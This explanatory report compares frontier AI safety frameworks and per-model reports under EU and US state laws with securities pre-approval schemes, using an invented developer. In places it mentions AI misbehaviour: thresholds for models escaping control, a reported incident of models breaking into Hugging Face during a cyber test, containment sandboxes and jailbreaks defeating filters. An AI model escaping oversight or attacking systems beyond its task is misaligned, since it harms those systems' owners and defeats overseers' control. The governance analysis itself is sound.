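# Frontier AI releases under a general safety framework and a report on each model

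## The general framework, the model report and the idea of pre-approval

Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their day, publish two kinds of safety document. In the framework, a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, across all its models. In the model report, the company describes a single model at the time of release, including the results of its safety tests and the safeguards added to it. Developers mostly call this report a "system card", California's legislature calls it a "transparency report", and the European Union's code of practice uses "Model Report". Several laws set the threshold for frontier models at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training.

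An invented developer, Larkfield, can show how a framework and model reports fit together. In January Larkfield publishes its framework. It promises to test every new model for the ability to help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack, and it sets a threshold, a level of capability at which it must take a stated step. In this case, it must hold back the release until it has built filters against misuse and tightened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). In March Larkfield releases a large model that tested below the threshold and publishes the scores in a model report. In June it releases a smaller, cheaper version, with a short report that relies on the March results. In October it has a much stronger model, which crosses the threshold. Larkfield builds the filters, tries to break them, and has to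 explain in its third report why it thinks they work.

The year's documents are one framework and three model reports. A reader needs the framework and the October model's report to judge the October release, because the report contains the test result and the framework contains the commitment that the result triggers.

A regulator could focus on the general framework, on each release, or on both. Checking every release gives the most control but takes everyone the most time. Pre-approval is a compromise in which the regulator approves the framework once, and later releases that conform to it need no further permission. Neither California nor the European Union uses pre-approval for frontier AI today, but securities regulators have used a similar system for decades, and their rules show what parts it needs.

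### Where the documents came from

The model report is older than the general framework. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. These were not concerned with catastrophic risks. Developers of large language models later adopted and expanded the format, and OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 included work by outside experts who had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

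According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names three founding documents from late 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and an introductory paper by METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one, which leaves at least eight of the twenty signatories without a framework.

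Legislation came last and built on what companies were already doing. The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Its text is broad, so a code of practice sets out how to comply. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that the code is technically voluntary, but a provider that chooses another route can expect closer scrutiny. Providers of the most advanced models who follow the code maintain a Safety and Security Framework and submit a separate Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them. Soder and Prović observe that the EU framework mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, but adds details such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. The EU rules also cover more models than the usual definition of a frontier model. They start at 10^25 training operations, a threshold that covered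 about 33 models in mid-2025.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the wording that METR quotes, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Because the statute includes the words "comply with", a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked embarrassment.

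### Five things an authority can do with a document

A duty to write a document does not determine what a public authority then does with it. There are five main possibilities, each giving the authority more control than the one before.

1. It can require publication. The authority need not read a word; it relies on researchers, journalists, customers and rivals to do so. California's duty to publish a framework starts here.

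2. It can receive a filing. The developer sends the document to the authority, which then has a dated record to hold against later events and can ask questions about it. The EU's Model Report is an example. Developers submit it when the model reaches the market or shortly afterwards, so the release does not wait for a reply.

3. It can set minimum content. Senate Bill 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, among them how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds. The developer has to describe its approach, whatever the approach is. The EU code constrains the approach as well: signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

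4. It can have the document audited. An outsider may carry out a compliance review, checking that the developer does what it promised in the framework, or an adequacy review, asking whether the promises are good enough in the first place. Some AI bills would give this work to private bodies under government licence.

5. It can approve the document. Until the authority agrees, the developer may not rely on it, and the product stays off the market.

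The order reflects legal force, not depth of scrutiny. An authority can approve a document after checking little more than its headings, while an auditor with no veto can spend three months inside the company. Authorities also combine these acts. In pre-approval, for example, the authority approves the general document and then only receives a filing for each product that follows. European law lets banks sell bonds in nearly the same way.

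### Pre-approval in European securities law

A prospectus is the document in which a company describes itself and its securities to investors before selling them to the public. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017), usually known as the Prospectus Regulation, forbids a company to publish a prospectus until a national authority has approved it. This is manageable for a single large sale of shares, but for a bank that sells similar bonds every few weeks, a full approval each time would be slow and mostly repetitive.

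Article 8 therefore lets such issuers use a base prospectus. It covers the bank and the types of security the bank plans to sell, and it includes a template, the "form of the final terms", for the details of each sale. When the bank sells a bond, it fills in the template and files the result with the authority as soon as practicable, if possible before the offer opens. The authority does not approve the final terms. In return, the bank may include only details of the security in them and may not use them to update the base prospectus.

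Article 23 requires the bank to publish a third document, a supplement, for every "significant new factor, material mistake or material inaccuracy" that could affect an investor's assessment. The supplement needs the authority's approval, which can take at most five working days. Investors who had already agreed to buy can generally withdraw within three working days of its publication, provided that the new fact came up before the offer closed or the securities reached them.

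| Document | Contents | What the authority does | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prospectus | The issuer, the types of security, a template for each sale | Approves it before publication | 12 months from approval |
| Final terms | The particulars of one sale | Receives them | That sale |
| Supplement | An important new fact or a correction | Approves it within 5 working days | As long as the base prospectus it amends |

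The base prospectus expires after twelve months. An offer already under way can continue only if the authority has approved a successor, and the issuer has published it, by the last day of the old one. The authority has ten working days to answer a submission, or twenty for the first draft from an issuer new to the market. Missing the deadline does not count as approval.

The value of the approval depends on what the authority checked. The Prospectus Regulation defines approval as the outcome of a check on completeness, consistency and comprehensibility, and a 2024 amendment expressly excludes the accuracy of the information from that definition. The authority also does not assess whether the bond is a sensible investment. For accuracy, the law relies on liability instead. The people responsible for the prospectus sign a declaration that, to the best of their knowledge, it accords with the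 facts, and investors can sue. The same kind of check would be a modest form of pre-approval for AI. An authority would confirm that Larkfield's framework covers the required subjects and is coherent. It would not confirm that the cyber threshold is set at the right level, which takes an adequacy review, or that Larkfield runs the tests it promised, which takes a compliance review.

The system stands or falls with the line between what the issuer must settle in advance and what it may leave for later. Commission Delegated Regulation 2019/980, which contains the detailed rules, draws that line item by item:

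- Category A information is fixed. It must be in the base prospectus when the authority approves it.
- Category B information is partly open. The base prospectus contains the principle, and the final terms supply details that nobody knew at the time of approval.
- Category C information can stay blank in the base prospectus, and the issuer gives it in the final terms.

The word "details" in Category B could let an issuer add a good deal that no authority has approved. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities, has therefore limited what can go in the blanks. *Issue specific details in case of Category B items* (2019), whose answer ESMA reissued in September 2026, allows only amounts, currencies, dates, time periods, percentages, reference rates, screen pages, names and places. ESMA gives the example of a certificate whose payout depends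 on a reference price. In the base prospectus, the issuer writes that if the final price is at least [blank] of the starting level, the holder receives [blank], and that below that level the holder receives [blank]. In the final terms, it fills in 80 per cent, 200 euros and 0 euros. The national authority does not see these three numbers in advance, but it has already approved the only sentence they can go into.

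The same law also lets a company earn lighter treatment for a document about the company itself. An issuer already on the market may draw up an annual account of its business, finances and governance, called a universal registration document. Once an authority has approved the document for one year, the issuer may file each new edition without prior approval, though the authority may review it at any time. An issuer that misses a year must seek approval again. An unapproved edition also needs approval before the issuer can use it as part of a prospectus. This may be the part of the Prospectus Regulation closest to an AI framework, because the document describes the organisation rather than the product.

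Recent amendments have kept the basic design. The 2024 amending regulation, whose last changes took effect in June 2026, bars issuers from using a supplement to add a new type of security to an existing base prospectus, unless they must do so to meet capital requirements. Otherwise, a new type needs a base prospectus that covers it. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1061* (2026), in force since 16 August 2026, rewrites many of the required contents but keeps Categories A, B and C. It also gives an authority 90 working days in total to decide on a prospectus, with longer periods for small companies and for issuers that ask for an extension. If the authority has not decided by then, it must end its review without approving the prospectus. A&O Shearman's *Prospectus regime changes in the EU* (2026) notes that a base prospectus approved before 5 June 2026 stays under the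 old rules until it expires. Anyone designing a pre-approval scheme for AI will likewise have to decide whether a framework cleared under last year's standard still covers this year's models.

### Shelf registration in the United States

American law achieves a similar result in a different way. A company that wants to sell securities to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it may not sell them until the statement takes effect. The SEC's Rule 415 lets a company register securities now and sell them later, in portions, when market conditions suit it. Lawyers call the supply of registered securities a shelf.

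American companies usually register a shelf on Form S-3, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* describes as a short-form registration statement that relies largely on reports the company has already filed. Each time the company sells from the shelf, it files a prospectus supplement with the price and terms of that sale. This document corresponds to the final terms in Europe, where a "supplement" is instead a document that updates or corrects the general one.

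SEC staff can review most companies' shelf registrations before they take effect. The largest companies, known as "well-known seasoned issuers", can file an automatic shelf registration, which takes effect as soon as it is filed, without prior review. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Significant Reforms to Registered Offering Framework* gives the threshold as $700 million of public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) or $1 billion of registered non-convertible debt.

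The companies with the most money at stake face the least checking in advance. When the SEC created the category in 2005, it reasoned that analysts, large investors and the press already follow such companies closely, and that anyone can examine the regular reports they file. A review before each offering would add little to what investors knew and could make the company miss a good time to sell. With or without a review, the SEC does not vouch for the securities, and American prospectuses carry a notice that it has neither approved nor disapproved them.

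In May 2026 the SEC proposed to make eligibility depend less on a company's size. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026), the proposal would drop Form S-3's one-year reporting history requirement and the $75 million minimum float required for many uses of the form, so a newly listed company of any size could use it immediately. For domestic companies, new categories based on stock exchange listing would replace the well-known seasoned issuer category. White & Case's *SEC’s Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026) summarises the reasoning that timely and current reports do more to ensure adequate disclosure than a company's size or the length of its record. Comments closed on 27 July 2026. The proposal would replace the thresholds above.

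Under the 2005 rules, the regulator trusts a company to issue securities quickly because many outsiders watch it, while the proposal would base that trust mainly on the company's reports being up to date. Either way, the automatic shelf is not pre-approval in the strict sense, because no official has to clear any document, including the general one. The company publishes and files its documents under fixed rules about content and is liable afterwards for false statements. The European base prospectus is the better model of pre-approval, and the automatic shelf shows how far a regulator may relax pre-approval once it trusts the issuer.

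### How far the comparison carries

The parallel with securities regulation is only a comparison. No known source shows that the drafters of AI laws took the pairing of a general document with a report on each model from that field. The closest thing to a link is a remark by the Frontier Model Forum that frameworks drew on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security, but the remark concerns how those sectors separate ordinary risks from exceptional ones and does not mention prospectuses. Other fields have comparable arrangements, such as the American rules that let makers of medical devices clear some future changes in advance.

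The most serious problem with the comparison is what remains unknown on the day of approval. When a bank leaves a percentage blank in January, everyone knows that the bank will later choose a percentage to fill it. A bond has no properties beyond those its terms and its issuer give it. Larkfield discovers its October model's capabilities by testing the model after training, rather than choosing them as a bank does, and they may include some that nobody had in mind when the authority read the framework.

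A defender of pre-approval can reasonably reply that frameworks exist to deal with capabilities that have not appeared yet. The Frontier Model Forum describes their structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated measures follow. On this view, Larkfield's cyber threshold works like a Category B item. The authority approves the sentence in January, and Larkfield fills in the score in October. The EU code requires at least one tier beyond the model's present level for the same purpose, since this leaves room on the scale for a stronger successor.

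The reply works for dangers on the list. But suppose Larkfield's October model also turns out to be extraordinarily good at persuading people to give up their savings, and the framework doesn't cover manipulation. There would be no blank for that finding. Securities law partly addresses this problem. An issuer can't introduce a new type of security by supplement and must go back for approval. Where a security fits none of the standard lists of contents, the European Commission requires the authority to decide with the issuer what the prospectus must contain. An AI law could copy both rules, applying them to new kinds of dangerous capability instead of new types of security.

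But a bank knows when it is selling a new type of security, because it designed the security. Larkfield would have to find out whether its model was a new type, and the tests most likely to reveal this are the ones in its framework, which look for dangers the framework already names. The Forum reports that some developers look further, by studying how people use their models after release and by consulting experts from fields outside the current list. This research can reveal an unexpected danger, but it may well do so after the model has been released under pre-approval.

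The American argument for lighter review of large issuers applies poorly to AI developers for a related reason. Analysts follow big companies closely and tell the market a great deal about them, and most of what they learned last year will still hold when a company sells its next bond. Outsiders also watch the leading AI developers closely, but they learn about models already in use, and the best-known developers are the most likely to build a model that goes beyond any yet studied.

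The remedies differ too. An investor who reads a worrying supplement in time can withdraw, and the loss from a bad bond falls mainly on people who chose to buy it. Someone hurt in a cyberattack that Larkfield's model made possible never read the framework or agreed to take any risk. If Larkfield had published the weights for anyone to download, it could quickly correct its report but could not recall the model.

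## What the general safety framework contains

In most frameworks, the developer first names the dangers it worries about, then describes how each could come about, and then makes its if-then promises, which set out thresholds, tests and responses. The rest covers who makes decisions and what happens when something goes wrong.

Published frameworks don't all cover every part of this outline. Of the twelve that METR surveyed in December 2025, all describe safeguards for released models, eleven cover protecting the weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Under the other five, a model could score low because the developer put too little effort into testing it.

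Two frameworks can cover the same subject even though only one contains a promise that an outsider can check. Many entries in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) are specific enough to serve as examples of checkable wording. The draft is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU code. METR does not recommend the text as it stands and warns that its safeguards may be too weak.

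### From dangers to tests

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common risk domains in METR's survey. Other domains vary by company. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, while Cohere, which builds models for businesses, lists malware and discriminatory outputs. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, leaves companies less choice. It requires signatories to assess certain specified risks every time and to look for others. METR's example, which follows the code, always covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN).

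American legislators define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and how it happens. In New York and Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If Larkfield's unexpectedly persuasive model swindled people out of more than $1 billion on its own, that could count as theft by false pretence. If a human fraudster directed it, the same loss would probably fall outside the definition. The EU code would require Larkfield to assess manipulation in either case.

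A threat scenario makes a risk domain testable by specifying who does the harm, what resources they have and which obstacle the model removes. Meta's framework, for example, describes small groups with low or moderate skills who become able to carry out complex biological laboratory procedures consistently. A tester can work out what to measure from that description. The opening list in the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is less specific. It flags the point at which a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which applies to any model that can improve a phishing email.

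The threshold then sets how much capability is too much. METR's example first describes its lower cyber tier in general terms, as a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. It then adds a measurement, which is that the model can solve, half of the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The next tier uses the same measure at 40 hours. If Larkfield instead wrote that its threshold was "significant assistance to attackers", a reader would not know which attackers it meant or what tools they already had.

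Even a precise threshold is of little use if the developer tests too late or not rigorously enough. A commitment to "regular testing" could mean a single round the week before launch. METR's example is more specific. It schedules light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or more staff get access to it, with a full assessment before release.

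Testers also have to try hard to get the best performance out of the model, a practice called elicitation. They may give it tools, extra computing time or special training, because users and attackers will eventually do the same. Samwald and colleagues add a safety margin in case testers missed something. They also require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which may catch some capabilities that nobody listed in advance.

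### From safeguards to outside assessment

In METR's example, the lower cyber tier requires identity checks on customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitoring for criminal use, and "best-effort" training and filtering to block harmful answers. At the higher tier, only highly vetted users get access, with background checks and limits on use, and the developer presumes that it will not publish the weights. A customer or inspector could observe these measures, but "best-effort" is a weak requirement because it describes how hard the developer tries, not what the filter must withstand. METR's biological entry sets a better standard, requiring the developer to verify that testers have spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats them all.

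A thief who has copied a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. A precise security entry therefore names the attackers that the protection should stop. METR's example uses security levels from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop most malicious attackers, and level 4 should stop sophisticated attackers working for a state. Someone could steal the weights before the final tests, so the developer must have the protection in place before it begins developing a model that will reach the tier. This means the developer has to predict which tier its next model will reach. A promise of "industry-standard security" doesn't require that prediction or specify who could still break in.

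The framework then needs a rule for acting on test results. If it says only that leadership will "consider" them, it permits a release after any result. Under the EU code, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. The signatory decides what "acceptable" means but must justify its criteria.

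The rule should also cover use inside the company. A model that writes code for its own developer can do harm before any customer sees it, so California's law refers to the decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", but a precise entry would, perhaps by stating the number of staff with access or the systems the model may change.

The person who applies the rule may have reasons to want the release. Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility into overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this part of the code by following a set structure in which the executive who monitors the risks is not also in charge of research or products. Readers can't tell from a phrase like "our safety team reviews every launch" whether the team can stop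 a launch.

The law often sets deadlines for reporting incidents, and the framework has to make it possible to meet them. The EU code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A useful framework explains how staff would notice an incident and who may switch the model off outside working hours. METR's higher cyber tier also requires direct lines to the national cybersecurity authorities.

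A vague promise of outside assessment, such as "We work with external experts", could mean a three-month investigation or an afternoon spent using the model. Signatories to the EU code commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These terms apply to monitoring after release, so a developer that wants outsiders to influence the release has to promise them access earlier and say what happens if they object.

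### What the laws and the code require

Senate Bill 53's list is now codified in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, both follow it closely. The codified text of New York's act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework duty starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At the federal level there is only a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act.

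| Subject | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER bill, section 4(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Framework duty from 1 January 2028 | Proposed; text of 22 July 2026 |
| Depth | High-level description, with reasons for key choices | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | As California | "Information relating to how" it carries out each subject |
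| Standards | Framework must be state of the art | National, international and industry standards | As California | As California | Widely accepted practices |
| Threat scenarios | For every identified risk | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Thresholds | Measurable capability tiers for the specified risks, one of them not yet reached | The developer's own thresholds and how it assesses them | As California | As California | The developer's own thresholds and how it assesses models against them |
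| Forecast of the next tier | Required | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Timing of tests | Trigger points, with reasons | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Safeguards | Outline of those needed at each tier | How it applies them after assessment | As California | As California | No separate item |
| Security of weights | Goal that names the attackers | Protection of unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | As California | As California | Protection of non-public weights |
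| Decision to proceed | Only if the risk is acceptable | Review before deployment or extensive internal use | As California | As California | Review of results to decide on deployment and internal use |
| Responsibility | Roles across all levels of the company | Internal governance practices | As California | As California | Internal governance practices |
| Incidents | Separate commitment outside the framework list | Identification and response | As California | As California | Identification and response |
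| Outside assessment | Whether and how outside input affects the decision | Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | As California | As California | Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
| Risks of internal use | Within the general rules | Separate item | Separate item | Separate item | Only in the decision to proceed |
| Updates | Process for updating | Criteria for updating; yearly review | As California | As California | Criteria for updating; yearly review |

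The three state lists cover the same ten subjects in the same order. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, since a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state. The clearest difference is that New York requires detail. A developer that wrote two general sentences under each of California's headings might argue that it had described its approach, but the same answer would be harder to defend in New York.

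The federal bill lists nine subjects for the framework. It requires the developer to describe how it reviews "such mitigation" before a release, but no item requires it to describe which safeguards it applies at a threshold. The bill also omits the states' separate item on the risks of internal use. Regulations could fill these gaps, because the bill directs a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

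The code requires more forecasting than any of the American texts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and give their assumptions. The estimate may be a range or a probability. These forecasts will often be wrong, but the AI Office and the company's own security team can use them to judge how long they have to prepare. But the public sees less under the code. The AI Office receives the full framework, and the company publishes a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. American developers must publish the framework itself, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

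### How three companies define thresholds and who decides

The leading developers' frameworks are broadly similar, but their thresholds for biological weapons measure different things. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the version in METR's survey, if its help to people with low or medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model that helps many novices make a weapon that rarely works could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

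Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. It applies this method to misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's policy used to link thresholds to responses most directly. Version 2.2 paired each "Capability Threshold" with a set of "Required Safeguards". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic replaced this design in its 2026 rewrite. The current version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a roadmap of safety goals and periodic Risk Reports, with notes on the older safety levels in an appendix.

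All three companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies. Anthropic's version 2.2 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since added a check by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic's log of changes, since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is weaker than a power to stop a release.

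### OpenAI's cyber levels and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful weaknesses and ways to exploit them. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

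The two levels also require safeguards at different times. A High model needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. This makes sense for a model that might do damage from inside the laboratory. In the 2025 text, however, OpenAI set no standard for Critical safeguards and said it would halt further development until it had specified one.

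Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

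Astra followed six months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI acted on that possibility without waiting for proof that Astra could break into critical systems. Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

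In a separate incident in July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved (Tarre, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which cites both developments as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the steps included tighter limits on network access and permissions, stronger sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), and a pause in the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite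 its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the paused run restarted on 28 August and that Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

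Because of the threshold, an internal test result led to a public warning and restrictions within days, nearly four weeks before the release. But OpenAI had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needs when it already had one. An outsider can compare the September release with what OpenAI said in August, but not with a safeguard standard from 2025, because there wasn't one. A forecast of the kind the EU code requires might have prompted OpenAI to write the standard earlier.

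### General promises and who sets the bar

Developers have decent reasons to keep some commitments general. Tests become outdated quickly, as the capture-the-flag scores show. If OpenAI had defined High as 80 per cent on that exercise, it would have tied a lasting commitment to a test that its models went from mostly failing to mostly passing in three months. General wording can also cover dangers that the framework doesn't list. A promise to manage "severe harm", for example, would cover Larkfield's persuasive model.

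Safeguards also improve. Samwald and colleagues accept that a company may find a more efficient method that protects people at least as well, and they want the code to encourage this. A framework that fixed every filter in January could discourage the developer from installing a better one in June.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI defends looser commitments as more honest. It thinks it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow in practice. GovAI adds that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

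The problem with a general commitment is that the developer sets its own standard and then judges whether it has met it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's new policy and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the direction of the misuse safeguards but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. It also calls the High cyber threshold vague and raises the concern that a model could greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work.

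Making frameworks binding can make the problem worse by encouraging companies to write vague commitments. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A court can identify a violation much more easily if the company promised to stop at the eight-hour mark than if it promised "appropriate" measures, so lawyers will see a reason to prefer the vaguer promise. New York's requirement of detail only partly counters this incentive.

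Publication limits how weak a safety framework can be when its developer would be embarrassed by comparison with others. Customers, researchers and rivals can compare frameworks, and a company with plainly weaker commitments has to explain itself. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't safely describe a weak safeguard as a strong one. Publication has less effect when all developers are vague about the same thing, as they may well be about safeguards for models they have not yet built.

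Much of the conflict goes away if a framework states the danger generally and the test precisely, as METR's cyber tier does. If the eight-hour test stops working, the developer can publicly replace it and explain why, while keeping the general sentence about damaging autonomous attacks. Until then, the specific number makes it harder to reinterpret the threshold after a bad result. Under the state laws, the developer still decides whether eight hours is the right number.

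## What the report on each model contains

The report on each model should include the model's score, along with everything else a reader needs to apply the framework to that release. The score can't go in the framework itself, which can set the eight-hour mark before the developer has trained the model.

A reader needs a model's test result to see how far the model is from a threshold and judge how likely the next one is to cross it. Suppose a Larkfield model crosses the cyber threshold once 40 per cent of novices who work with it can complete a practice break-in. Larkfield reported that its March model was below the threshold, which would be true at 5 per cent and also at 38. The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried. If each novice had one afternoon and a plain chat window, 38 per cent might have become 50 with a week and better tools, which would mean the March model was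 already over the threshold.

Larkfield has more to explain about its October model, because it released that model with filters. A skilled attacker may need no more than an hour to get past a filter that stops 99 per cent of ordinary harmful requests, so the report needs to include the results of serious attempts to break the filters. Larkfield also has to state which version of the model each result comes from, so that readers don't misjudge the model's capability or its protection. Testers usually measure capability on a version without filters and protection on the version that customers get.

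Some risk remains even when the filters work as measured. Larkfield should describe this risk, name any outsiders who checked the work, and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. It should also describe how it intends the model to behave, since nobody can tell whether an answer is a malfunction without knowing that.

For years developers chose how much of this to publish. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Their co-author Markus Anderljung was later a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code. The code requires each report to cover far more items than California's law does.

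### The EU Model Report, measure by measure

Under Measure 7.1 of the code by Samwald and colleagues, the developer gives a high-level account of the model's architecture, its training method and data, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has. The developer also explains how these differ from those of its other models on the market. It describes how people use the model or will probably use it, including any use inside the company to build, oversee or test other models. It lists every version on the market or in use and explains how their safeguards and risks differ. It also specifies the model's intended behaviour, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything).

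Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Larkfield, one condition might be that someone publishes a technique that defeats all its filters. Writing these conditions down in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain such an event away later. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

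The evidence goes under Measure 7.3, which is by far the longest. On risks and tests, the developer provides:

- its process for finding risks beyond those the code specifies, and its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products;
- the results of its risk modelling, an estimate of each risk, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the model's fully elicited abilities;
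- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and comparisons with human scores and between versions;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any transcript that materially shaped its understanding of a risk;
- the access and resources that its own testers and the outside evaluators had, although the evaluators may send their part straight to the AI Office.

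The samples have to be random because a developer could otherwise choose flattering ones. An official can't verify a score from five samples, but may well notice that the model failed because a tool crashed, or that the grader marked good answers as bad. The AI Office can ask for more samples. A developer that relies on the code's exemption for models similar to an earlier safe one must also justify that in the report.

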